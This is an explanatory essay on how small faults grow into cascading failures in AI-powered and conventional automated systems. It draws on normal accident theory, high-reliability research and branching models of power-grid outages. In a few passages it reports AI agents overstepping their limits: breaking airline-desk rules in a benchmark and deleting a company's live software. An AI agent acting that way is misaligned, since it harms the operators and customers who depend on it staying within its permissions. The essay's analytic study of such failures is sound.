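# How small errors grow into large failures: AI compared with other automation

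## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Automated systems run power grids, aircraft, factories and payment networks, and a growing number contain AI. Every day in these systems, sensors drift, programs read dates in the wrong format, and models mislabel photographs. Almost all of these small errors waste only a few minutes of someone's time, but occasionally one sets off a chain of failures that ends in a regional blackout or a plane crash.

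Engineers have studied such sequences for decades, especially in power networks, and AI researchers came to the subject later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave an early definition of accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when people specify the wrong objective, train a system carelessly or make other mistakes in building it. That definition covers how an accident starts, but not how far the damage then spreads or whether it spreads further when the system includes a model trained on data. Specialists disagree on that last point, partly because they mean different things by the question.

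### The terms

*Conventional automation* means machines or software that follow rules people wrote, such as a lift, a payroll program or a thermostat. An *AI-powered system* is an automated system in which a model trained on data makes some of the decisions. The rest of the system consists of ordinary cables, databases and code, any of which can fail independently of the model. An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. For example, an agent might read a bug report, edit the code and put the new version into service.

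A *fault* is the first thing that goes wrong, such as a broken part, a wrong line of code or a wrong model output. A *cascade* is a sequence in which one failure causes further failures. A *barrier* is anything that stops a fault from growing, such as a check, a limit, a backup or a human decision. The *escalation probability* is the chance that a given fault grows into a large harm. A harm counts as large if it meets a threshold that people set in advance, such as a death or a loss above some sum.

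Suppose damp gets into a garden lamp and short-circuits it. The circuit breaker cuts the power, and the next morning the owner resets it and buys a new lamp. Next door, an identical lamp shorts in the same way, but the cellar pump is on the same circuit and loses power too. The owners are away, and it rains for two days. The cellar floods, water reaches the boiler and stops it, and the upstairs pipes burst in the frost that follows. No AI was involved in either house. The initial fault was the same, and the breaker worked correctly both times. The damage depended on the wiring, the weather and whether anyone was home to notice.

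Some safety researchers would object to calling the lamp "the fault". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes its approach from systems safety, a school of engineering that attributes accidents to the structure of the whole system, with several contributing causes instead of a single chain. It also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who traced some accidents to complexity and a lack of slack. On this view, the shared circuit caused the flood as much as the lamp did. The objection is fair, and it means that "the first thing that goes wrong" depends partly on where we choose to begin counting. Any rate requires that choice, though, and the arithmetic shows how much can depend on it.

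### How often faults occur and how often they grow

How often large harms happen is the product of two other quantities:

yearly rate of large harms = yearly rate of faults × escalation probability

A system with 1,000 faults a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of growing into a large harm, would cause 0.01 large harms a year on average, or one per century. A system with only 10 faults a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing, would cause large harms at the same rate. Comparing only the number of faults would make the first system look a hundred times worse, while comparing only the chance that each fault grows would make the second look a hundred times worse.

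So "AI makes more mistakes" and "AI mistakes grow more" are separate claims, and neither implies the other. Suppose a company replaces the 1,000-fault system with an AI-powered one that makes half as many errors but acts faster and reaches more equipment, so that the escalation probability rises tenfold to 1 in 10,000. The new system would cause 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 large harms a year, five times the old rate. A replacement that made twice as many errors as the old system, but had barriers that cut the escalation probability to 1 in a million, would lower the rate to 0.002.

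The escalation probability depends on what gets counted as a fault. Suppose the operators of the 10-fault system also start to log trivial slips, 990 a year, none of which could ever grow. The log now shows 1,000 faults a year, but large harms still occur at 0.01 a year, so the measured escalation probability falls to 1 in 100,000 although nobody has changed the machine. The two systems in the example could be the same system with its faults logged differently. This is a problem for any comparison with AI, because researchers can count a language model's wrong answers by the thousand, while a factory may record a fault only when something stops working. Escalation probabilities are comparable only if the same kind of event is counted on both sides.

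*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents break rules separately from how severe the violations are. It evaluates 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. For safety, it uses a classical definition of risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the expected severity when it does. The safety test simulates an airline customer-service desk, where an agent could break a rule by refunding the wrong amount or changing a booking without authority. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 20% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one that commits high-severity violations in 5% of them, since 0.20 × 0.25 and 0.05 × 1 both equal 0.05.

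The most recent models broke rules markedly less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. This is decent evidence that one type of error is becoming less frequent on one narrow set of tasks. It is much weaker evidence of how errors escalate, because another language model graded the severity of each violation, and an error in a simulated refund can't spread through a bank or accounts department. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

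### Only with AI, more likely with AI, or differently with AI

People who ask whether runaway failures are peculiar to AI may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that cascades occur *only* with AI. A single cascade in a system without AI, such as the flooded cellar, refutes this. Hardly anyone defends the claim outright, but commentators implicitly rely on it when they treat an AI tool's involvement in an outage as the explanation. Amazon disputed that inference after one of its own outages, saying that any tool could have caused it.

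Another is that cascades are *more likely* with AI. By the formula, this could mean that AI-powered systems have more faults, that their faults grow more often, or both. The answer may also depend on what the AI is compared with. An AI model that runs a warehouse could replace a rule-based program, a team of people or nothing.

The remaining claim is that cascades happen by *different mechanisms* with AI. This can be true even if cascades are no more likely, since a technology can create new ways to fail while removing old ones. AI could also make cascades more common without any new mechanism, because people install it in more places. One well-traced incident or a good experiment may be enough to show a different mechanism, but showing that cascades are more likely requires counting faults and harms in comparable systems.

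A review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, uses a similar division. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, looked at AI security in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and health care, and sorted the ways that failures spread into those that AI inherits, those that it intensifies and those that are new in kind:

- Cascades through the ordinary dependencies between infrastructures are inherited, though AI adds further connections in software.
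- Reliance on shared models intensifies an old risk, because a single compromised model can affect many operators at once.
- The new kind includes spread at machine speed, which leaves people less time to step in, and automated protection that reinforces a disturbance when it should damp it.

The sorting relies more on judgement than on measurement. Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources, of which only 23 dealt with spread between systems, and described the empirical evidence as sparse. The "new" label is also debatable, since the breaker in the flooded house was an automatic protective device that switched off the pump by working as intended.

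### The answers on offer

An early statement of the worried view is *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Arnold and Toner wrote that AI could cause more accidents than other technologies known for famous disasters, such as the space shuttle and nuclear power. One of their reasons is that shuttles and reactors are few, whereas AI will be used throughout society and will have many more opportunities to go wrong. The other is that modern AI does some tasks so well that even experienced users stop checking it.

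These two reasons affect different parts of the formula. Wide use raises the number of faults, and would do so even if each AI fault were much less dangerous than a reactor fault. Misplaced trust raises the escalation probability, because a person who has stopped checking no longer acts as a barrier.

Arnold and Toner also list conditions that make severe AI accidents more likely: competitive pressure, complexity, systems too fast for people to intervene in, untrained or inattentive users, and the use of one model in many places. In a complex system, an AI component's error can send "ripple effects" through everything that depends on it. Their example of competitive pressure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which they note does not use machine learning. Two of these aircraft crashed, and hundreds of people died. Their example of the danger of many identical copies is Microsoft Windows. The conditions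 on their list therefore apply to automation generally. Singling out AI makes sense only if AI-powered systems tend to meet several of these conditions at once, which is plausible, but the brief offers no counts to support it.

Their fictional blackout has the same ambiguity. An engineer at a grid operator accidentally feeds simulated data into a public data stream, and the data show a huge surplus of electricity. A power company's machine-learning software reads the stream, predicts losses and shuts down several large plants. The engineer's mistake lasts only a few seconds, but the region loses power. The story illustrates well how a small fault can grow, but a person made the original mistake, and a conventional program with the rule "shut plants down when the expected profit falls below zero" could have done the same damage. The failure depends on fast automatic action on data that nobody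 has checked.

A sharper contrast between AI and older technology comes from two reliability engineers. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide an AI system into eleven layers, with hardware and electrical power at the bottom, data and models in the middle and AI agents at the top. Failures, they argue, rarely stay in one layer, and this sets AI apart from many traditional engineering settings, where failures are "more localized and predictable". They describe three patterns:

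- Trouble can rise from below. A badly calibrated vibration sensor on a train leads a model to report defects that do not exist, and the railway reschedules trains for no reason.
- Trouble can descend from above, as when software agents that bid in an electricity market overload the control systems and destabilise the physical grid.
- Trouble can feed on itself. A medical model retrained on its own output absorbs its own errors, and the next version is worse.

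Only the self-feeding pattern clearly depends on a system that learns. A simple alarm with a fixed threshold would also raise false warnings if its sensor were off, and trading programs with hand-written rules can together strain a market. Something like the self-feeding pattern also occurs outside learning systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists growth through outputs that become inputs among the properties of complex systems in general. The three patterns are illustrations, not measured cases. For the contrast with traditional engineering, Lin and Zhang cite one paper, by Elder and colleagues. Its title concerns the effect of AI reliability on risky decisions, which makes it an unlikely source of evidence on how faults spread in bridges, turbines or payroll software.

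There are other reasons to expect more cascades with AI. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, AI links domains that used to be separate, so a failure in one can reach the others. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) focuses on comprehension. It argues that as AI components take on more and broader roles, operators understand the whole system less well, and accidents they cannot make sense of become more frequent. The first argument would apply to any technology that joins systems, but the second is more specific to AI, because nobody can work out a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its parts the way a programmer can read a rule.

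Others see an old problem in a new setting. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, write that cascading failures are common in many fields, and that engineers have studied them extensively in power grids and in networks of connected devices. In the mechanism they describe, which is not specific to AI, components depend on one another physically or logically, so a malfunction in one changes the state of the next, and the effects keep spreading unless they are controlled in time. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, similarly argue that AI developers face the same organisational pressures that preceded the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes, however capable their systems become.

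In the same passage, Xing and Lin write that AI systems become increasingly vulnerable to cascades as they grow more complex. They attribute this to the many interactions within and between layers, decisions that are hard to inspect, and poor visibility between layers, which may let an error in one go unnoticed in the next. They reject "only with AI" but lean towards "more likely with AI". Their reasons are similar to Lin and Zhang's, which is unsurprising because Lin co-wrote both chapters for the same book.

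The two chapters differ on how faults behave in conventional systems. If these faults mostly stay local, as one chapter holds, then AI marks a real break. If they often spread as far as they do in power grids, much of the contrast disappears and the remaining difference is one of degree. Neither the two chapters nor the CSET brief estimates an escalation probability for either kind of system.

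## Accidents caused by complexity and tight coupling

The cellar flooded because of several coincidences. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies make such coincidences inevitable in the long run, however careful their operators are. He developed this theory after studying an accident at a nuclear power plant.

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania used two loops of water. Water in the first loop carried heat away from the reactor core, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. It passed the heat to the second loop, where water turned to steam and drove a turbine. Early on 28 March 1979, the accident unfolded as follows:

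1. Workers were trying to clear a blockage in equipment on the second loop when the pumps that fed water into that loop stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor core keeps giving off heat after shutdown and still needs cooling.
2. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes shut. No water got through, and the operators took about eight minutes to notice.
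3. Pressure in the first loop rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as it should, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.
4. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close.
5. Emergency pumps began to inject water into the first loop. The loop was short of water, but pockets of steam had formed in it and pushed up the level in the one tank where the operators could read it. Fearing that the loop was too full, they cut the injection back, and the core began to melt.

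*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and in the fourth, a newly installed safety device, the indicator light, failed. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four on its own. More than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong. The plant came close to a disastrous release of radioactivity.

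Critics blamed the operators for cutting the injection, but the operators had learned to do that in training. The designers had never considered that steam pockets could make the readings misleading. The operators could not cope with the combination of problems, which nobody had foreseen and which they had little time to understand.

### Perrow's two dimensions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow sorted systems by two properties, *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Signs of this include parts packed closely together, feedback loops, and instruments that measure something only indirectly. A system is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that a change in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Its steps can't wait or change order, and its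 only backups are the ones the designers put in.

Perrow treated the two properties as independent, which gives four kinds of system:

| | Mostly foreseeable (linear) interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

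When part of a dam fails, everyone understands what is happening, but nobody can isolate the damage. A university has many unexpected interactions but also plenty of slack. A colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both the university's unexpected interactions and the dam's lack of slack. Perrow called the resulting accidents *normal accidents* or *system accidents* because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

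A short commentary, *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, points out that complexity and coupling are conditions, which can't cause an accident unless some small failure sets it off. In the formula given earlier, complexity and coupling raise the escalation probability, while ordinary wear and human slips cause the faults. Whether an accident is "inevitable" depends on how many systems are running and for how long. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year, its chance over 40 years is about 0.4%. With 400 such plants, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 80%.

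System accidents are also a small minority, far less common than what Perrow called component failure accidents, in which something breaks and the consequences follow in an expected way. *Accidents, Normal* excludes the *Challenger* explosion, the Chernobyl disaster and the Bhopal gas leak in India from the theory because large, avoidable mistakes caused them.

The Bhopal leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as a nearby population that had no warning, were missing. This is one of the few real counts that help estimate how likely an accident is to escalate, but the estimate is rough because zero in 17 is statistically compatible with any probability up to about 16%.

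### Why a safety device can add risk

After an accident, engineers usually add alarms, backups and automatic cut-outs. Perrow thought that in complex systems this could backfire, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which left the operators more confused than before, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*.

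Backups can also encourage people to take risks. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) give the example of *Challenger*, which managers launched in cold weather partly because each joint had a second rubber seal behind the first. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

An added device makes matters worse when it causes more harm than it prevents. In an invented example, a plant has 100 faults a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing into a large harm, which gives 0.1 large harms a year. A new alarm halves that to 0.05, but it also gives 20 false alarms a year. Each has a 1 in 200 chance of provoking a disastrous response, which adds 0.1 and brings the total to 0.15. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the alarm would add only 0.002 and would be worth having. Perrow's examples prove that added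 devices sometimes make matters worse, but they don't establish how often.

Perrow saw a similar problem in how organisations make decisions. Tightly coupled systems need fast decisions from the top, where someone can see the whole plant, but complex systems need decisions from the people closest to the equipment, who are the only ones likely to understand an odd combination of small failures. He doubted that an organisation could do both.

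He advised abandoning the systems that could do the most damage, scaling them back, or redesigning them with fewer interactions and more slack. Redesign has worked in some fields, such as air traffic control, where rules on separation and narrow routes loosened the coupling. A technology's place in the table can therefore change, which matters for the later argument about AI.

### High-reliability organisations

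Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous technology for many years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams. These organisations had deep technical knowledge, paid attention to small problems and let the people with the most expertise make decisions in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. If this is right, strong shared goals combined with local authority can solve the problem that Perrow thought was nearly impossible to solve.

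The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons forces. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes one near miss from 1979. Missile-warning computers received data from a training tape just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate for a Soviet attack that had not happened.

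Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents, because their own interests and the pressure to keep operating came before safety. But no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses could show either how lucky the forces were or how well their defences held. Sagan's evidence is strong on how the organisations behaved, but much weaker on how close any single fault came to disaster.

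Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of the high-reliability research. The researchers picked organisations because of their good records, so they couldn't tell whether the practices they saw had produced those records. Organisations with bad records may have had the same practices. The organisations studied also used stable, well-understood technology, and safety was often their main purpose.

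The sailor's authority to abort a landing also depends on circumstances, because an emergency stop protects people only if the stopped state is safe. In peacetime there is little traffic around a carrier, so aborting is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may come dangerously close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes one attempt to reconcile the two schools, in which Shrivastava and colleagues proposed that each theory applies to a different period in an organisation's life. A well-run organisation gradually drifts away from its written procedures as staff find quicker ways to work. If an emergency then demands close coordination, the staff are unprepared and a system accident becomes possible. This is plausible, but it makes the high-reliability theory harder to refute, because after any accident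 its defenders can say that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable.

### Whether anyone can measure complexity

Leveson and colleagues object that accidents are not concentrated in complex, tightly coupled systems, as Perrow's table implies they should be. Commercial aircraft are in that category but have a very low accident rate, while many manufacturing plants, such as oil refineries and chemical plants, have high rates even though Perrow rated manufacturing as low-risk.

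The example of chemical plants is unfair because Perrow listed them separately and classed them as both complex and tightly coupled. His theory also concerns system accidents, not accidents in general. Testing it properly would require separating system accidents from other accidents by judging what the designers could have anticipated, and that judgement is made after the accident, when everything looks easier to anticipate.

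The more serious objection is that Perrow listed features that make a system complex but gave no scale for measuring them. He also assigned whole industries to one place in the table, although designs within an industry differ. For example, he put space missions among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet spacecraft engineers deliberately use loosely coupled designs. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. If so, the table can't explain those accidents, because he used them to draw it up.

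*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* describes another difficulty, which is that a clean record never rules out a later accident. Any claim about rare events has this problem, and the usual remedy is to compare many similar plants instead of waiting for one to fail.

*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that researchers had tested normal accident theory very few times since 1984. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) tested it on 70 US oil refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf used a refinery's resources as a factor associated with coupling, which makes sense if spare staff and money provide slack. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = 0.01). If there were no real relationship, a result at least this strong would appear in about one sample in a hundred.

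Wolf's title claims more than this result supports. A refinery short of resources probably also puts off maintenance and hires less experienced staff, which would make it less reliable even if Perrow were wrong about coupling. Leveson and colleagues also argue that reliability is not the same as safety, since a plant can produce chemicals without interruption while poisoning its neighbours. Still, a comparison of 70 similar plants is better evidence than a table of whole industries.

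### Failures of control and failures of procurement

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools wrongly assume that accidents begin with something failing. Her main counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced a burst of sensor noise, as the engineers had expected. The software treated the noise as a sign that the craft had landed and shut off the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, but nobody had accounted for how they would affect each other.

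She and her colleagues therefore treat an accident as a failure of control. They describe safety as limits that a system must stay within, such as "the engines must not stop until the craft is on the ground". Whoever or whatever enforces a limit needs an accurate picture of the system's state. Many accidents happen because that picture is wrong, as it was for the lander's software and for the operators at Three Mile Island. The remedy may be a better sensor or a simpler design, and it often adds no complexity.

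This account covers accidents that Perrow's definition handles badly, and engineers can apply it before anything goes wrong. But as an explanation, it fits almost any accident in hindsight, because one can always name a limit that nobody enforced. It also gives no reason to expect more accidents from one kind of technology than from another.

*Machine Failing* traces accidents to the years before a system enters service. It argues that both older schools look at how armed forces operate software and neglect how they buy it. Contractors often design military software in a fixed sequence of stages, and its users try it only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. The article describes three consequences: the controls are confusing, dangerous conditions of use go undiscovered, and known problems remain unfixed.

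The clearest example of Perrow's theory is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The theory poorly explains the failure of the Patriot missile-defence system, because engineers understood its clock error and had a correction for it before the error contributed to 28 deaths.

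The article makes a good case that procurement matters, but a weaker one that it explains military accidents better than the older theories do. It relies on three case studies of accidents and one of software that performed well in the 2021 Kabul airlift. We can't tell how much the procurement process raises the risk without knowing how many systems came out of it and never caused an accident. The explanations also overlap. A confusing display makes a system's interactions harder to understand, so bad procurement may be one way that Perrow's complexity arises.

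### AI and the dangerous corner

Several researchers have argued that AI belongs with nuclear plants in Perrow's table. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, claims that emerging AI systems meet all the criteria for normal accidents and that many applications may be even more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation. His reasons are a mixture:

- Trained models are opaque, so operators may not know why a model failed or even what a near miss would look like. They would then lose the warnings that near misses usually provide. This is a property of the models themselves.
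- Software contains an average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. This is true of conventional programs too.
- AI systems act quickly and in close connection with others, for instance in financial markets and on battlefields. This depends on where people install them.
- Companies and armies under competitive pressure sacrifice safety for performance. This is a fact about organisations.

Maas recognises that an AI system's connections affect its risk, so he exempts algorithms that advise on criminal sentences, because courts and other institutions act on the advice slowly enough to catch errors. That exemption covers less than it did in 2018, since AI agents now take actions themselves, such as changing software that is already in service. The tighter coupling he worried about now exists in at least some fields. His claim that accidents are inevitable is harder to check, because he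 gives no date or rate.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* replaces this general judgment with scores. Users of its method rate how tightly an AI component is coupled to its surroundings and how complex the interactions are. They also estimate how long its outputs take to have an effect, how well people can observe the system and how easily they can correct it. Part of the analysis is repeated for each thing the AI controls. The same model could therefore get a low score in one setting and a high one in another, since under this method much of the danger comes from the model's connections to its surroundings.

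The scores don't predict harm very well, however. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016, gets the worst possible rating for accident risk, although Microsoft's loss was to its reputation. The guide puts the worst damage from a robot vacuum cleaner at a few hundred dollars, but a footnote describes a similar robot that caught a sleeping person's hair, and paramedics had to free her. These examples don't show whether systems with high scores have more accidents.

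The same guide contains better evidence that learning can add complexity. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built controllers that adjusted their own settings from incoming data. Some ran smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate and then settled down. During quiet periods, the data varied too little for the controller to work out the right settings, so the settings drifted. The oscillation then made the data vary enough for the controller to correct them. Neither a thermostat with fixed rules nor a model whose settings stay fixed during use can fail this way, so the example supports Perrow's worry only for systems that keep learning while they operate.

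Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, classed the AI of their time with universities, as complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. They expected future AI to be both complex and tightly coupled, which is the dangerous combination. Coupling has increased as they expected, since agents now routinely pass outputs between models and tools, and developers often use one model to check another.

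Their evidence of complexity is less convincing. They cite the 175 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but having many parts does not make a system's interactions hard to foresee. A long brick wall also has many parts, and they interact predictably. Their better example is machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check each step before its errors reached the next. A single neural network now does the whole job, and this design removes those barriers.

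Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's complexity and tight coupling. The first is that AI is easy to obtain, which is close to Arnold and Toner's point about wide use. The second is that AI models are accurate only up to a certain level. Both mainly affect the number of faults.

They also say that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as Perrow had described, but *Accidents, Normal* excludes it as a case of avoidable mistakes. If researchers can't agree on whether Chernobyl was a normal accident, they will struggle to agree on whether the term fits an AI agent deleting a company's live software. An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that such a deletion follows from the permissions that people gave the agent. In Perrow's terms, those people chose the tight coupling. They could have loosened it by requiring confirmation before important actions, as Bianchi and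 colleagues recommend for self-driving cars.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) starts from Leveson's work instead and attributes the hazard to the whole system of software, people and institutions. One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of automated risk profiles. The risk profiling system used illegitimate data, did not account for how a false accusation would affect a family, and had no safeguards to correct one.

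In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the system was not designed to recognise crossing lorries and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

Dobbe's argument can't show that AI is more dangerous than other automation, because his definition of AI includes programs with hand-written logic. His cases are also not normal accidents in Perrow's sense, because they were foreseeable. A car that was never designed to detect crossing traffic will predictably fail to brake for it, and officials can foresee that false accusations will harm families. These cases fit Leveson's account of missing controls much better than the prediction that AI will fail through combinations nobody could foresee.

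## How one failure triggers others in conventional automation

Perrow described the conditions in which small failures combine but gave no way to measure those conditions. Engineers who study blackouts use a cruder model based on a single number, the average number of further failures each failure causes, which they can estimate from outage records.

### The branching model

In the branching model of a cascade, each failure is a parent, and the failures it directly causes are its children. The *spread factor*, λ, is the average number of children per failure. Mathematicians devised the model in the nineteenth century to work out how often family names die out, and epidemiologists now use it for infections.

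One first failure causes λ others on average. Each of those causes λ more, which makes λ² in the next generation, then λ³, and so on. If λ is below 1, the generations shrink, and the average total, counting the first failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

When the spread factor λ is 0.5, the average total is 2 failures. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100, so a 10% increase in λ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the average number of failures by ten.

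Most cascades are far from the average. The table below assumes the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent rare events.

| λ | Average total failures | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | less than 1 in 10 billion | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1 in 14 | about 1 in 60 |

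If "large harm" means at least 100 failures, the third column gives the escalation probability. Even at λ = 0.99, more than half of all cascades stop after one or two failures, but the average is 100 failures because a few cascades are very large.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very large events are much more common than the typical event would suggest. When λ is 0.5, each generation is about half the size of the one before, so a long cascade requires many unlucky generations in a row, and each extra failure makes the total less likely by a roughly constant factor. Near λ = 1, the generations hardly shrink, so a cascade that has grown large by chance tends to stay large for a while. At exactly λ = 1, the chance of n or more failures is about 0.8/√n when n is large, so making n 100 times larger makes the chance only 10 times smaller.

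When λ is above 1, some cascades continue until no parts are left to fail or someone stops them. With λ = 1.2, about 31% of first failures would set off such a cascade, and the effects of the rest would die out. An operator can therefore run a dangerous system for some time and see mostly small faults.

### How a failed part overloads its neighbours

In power grids, failures spread mainly because the electricity a failed line was carrying shifts to other lines. Suppose five identical lines, each with a limit of 100 units, share a load of 300, or 60 each. If one fails, the other four carry 75 each. If a second fails, the remaining three carry 100 each, which is their limit. Now suppose demand rises to 425 units on a hot afternoon, or 85 per line. A single failure then puts about 106 units on each of the other four, overloading them all. λ is much higher in the afternoon, even though the equipment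 is the same.

Dobson, Carreras and Newman turned this into a general model in *A loading-dependent model of probabilistic cascading failure* (2005). Each part starts with a random load, and each failure adds a fixed amount of load to every other part. In this model, λ is approximately the number of parts a failure adds load to, times the chance that the extra load pushes a given part over its limit. If a failure adds load to 1,000 parts and each has a 0.05% chance of failing, λ is 0.5. If heavier demand raises that chance to 0.09%, λ rises to 0.9.

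Real networks don't share the load evenly. Current divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties, so the next line to fail may be far away. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015), which Dobson co-wrote, maps these links by connecting two lines when the failure of one tends to precede the failure of the other in simulations. Cascades move between neighbours on this map, which may be far apart on the ground. A utility that protected only the lines next to a fault could therefore miss the next one to fail.

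Computer networks shift load too. When a server fails, others take over its requests. They may also receive extra requests, because programs that get no answer usually send theirs again.

### Estimates from outage records

Utilities record when each line goes out of service, but seldom which outage caused which. In *Using transmission line outage data to estimate cascading failure propagation in an electric power system* (2008), Ren and Dobson therefore used timing to group outages in nine years of records from a network of about 200 lines. They treated an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, and as the start of a new generation within the same cascade if it came more than a minute but no more than an hour after.

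The estimate of λ is then the number of outages after the first generation divided by the total number of outages. If the records contained 800 first-generation outages and 200 later ones, λ would be 200/1,000 = 0.2. Ren and Dobson estimated that each outage led to roughly 0.25 further outages on average.

Large blackouts are much more common than they would be if λ stayed at 0.25 throughout. In that case, only about 1 in 10 million first outages would lead to a cascade of 20 lines, so a utility with 500 first outages a year would have one about every 20,000 years.

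Dobson later offered an explanation in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (2018). He found that the number of generations in recorded cascades follows a Zipf distribution, another heavy-tailed pattern, which means that the longer a cascade has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. If, for example, the chance that a cascade reaches generation k were 1/k², a cascade in its first generation would have a 25% chance of reaching a second, while one in its fifth would have a 69% chance of reaching a sixth.

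Load shifting would produce this pattern, since each lost line puts more strain on the rest of the grid. A mix of calm and stormy days would produce it too. If λ is always 0.1 in calm weather and 0.8 in storms, most of the cascades that reach a fifth generation will be storm cascades, so λ will appear to rise across generations even though it stays constant within each cascade. In either case, the average λ from ordinary days is a poor guide to days with large cascades.

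### What the model leaves out

Grouping failures by time can make λ seem higher than it is, because a thunderstorm that knocks out five unrelated lines within an hour looks like a cascade. Failures that share a cause can also do great harm even when λ is low. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024, the crashes didn't have to spread from one computer to another, so λ could have been zero despite the enormous harm.

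An analyst who counts only one kind of failure can also underestimate how far failures spread. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) tracked failed lines, lost electricity supply and isolated parts of the network together. The combined estimates of spread were higher than those for any one type alone, so the system was closer to the critical point than it appeared from line failures alone.

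Suppose, for example, that each failed power line causes 0.6 further line failures and 0.3 pump failures on average, and each failed pump causes 0.6 pump failures and 0.3 line failures. Someone who studies only how lines trip other lines would get λ = 0.6 and expect 2.5 failures in total. But each failure causes an average of 0.9 others when both kinds are counted, so the average total is 10. In a system that contains software, machines and people, the estimate likewise depends on which kinds of failure the analyst chooses to count.

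The basic model also leaves out time, so it gives the same total whether the generations are a second or a week apart, although people can step in only if there is enough time. It treats all failures as equal, whether a line serves one farm or a city. It also assumes that a repaired part causes no more trouble, which was badly wrong in one of the cases below.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force investigated and published its final report in April 2004. According to the report, the failure grew as follows:

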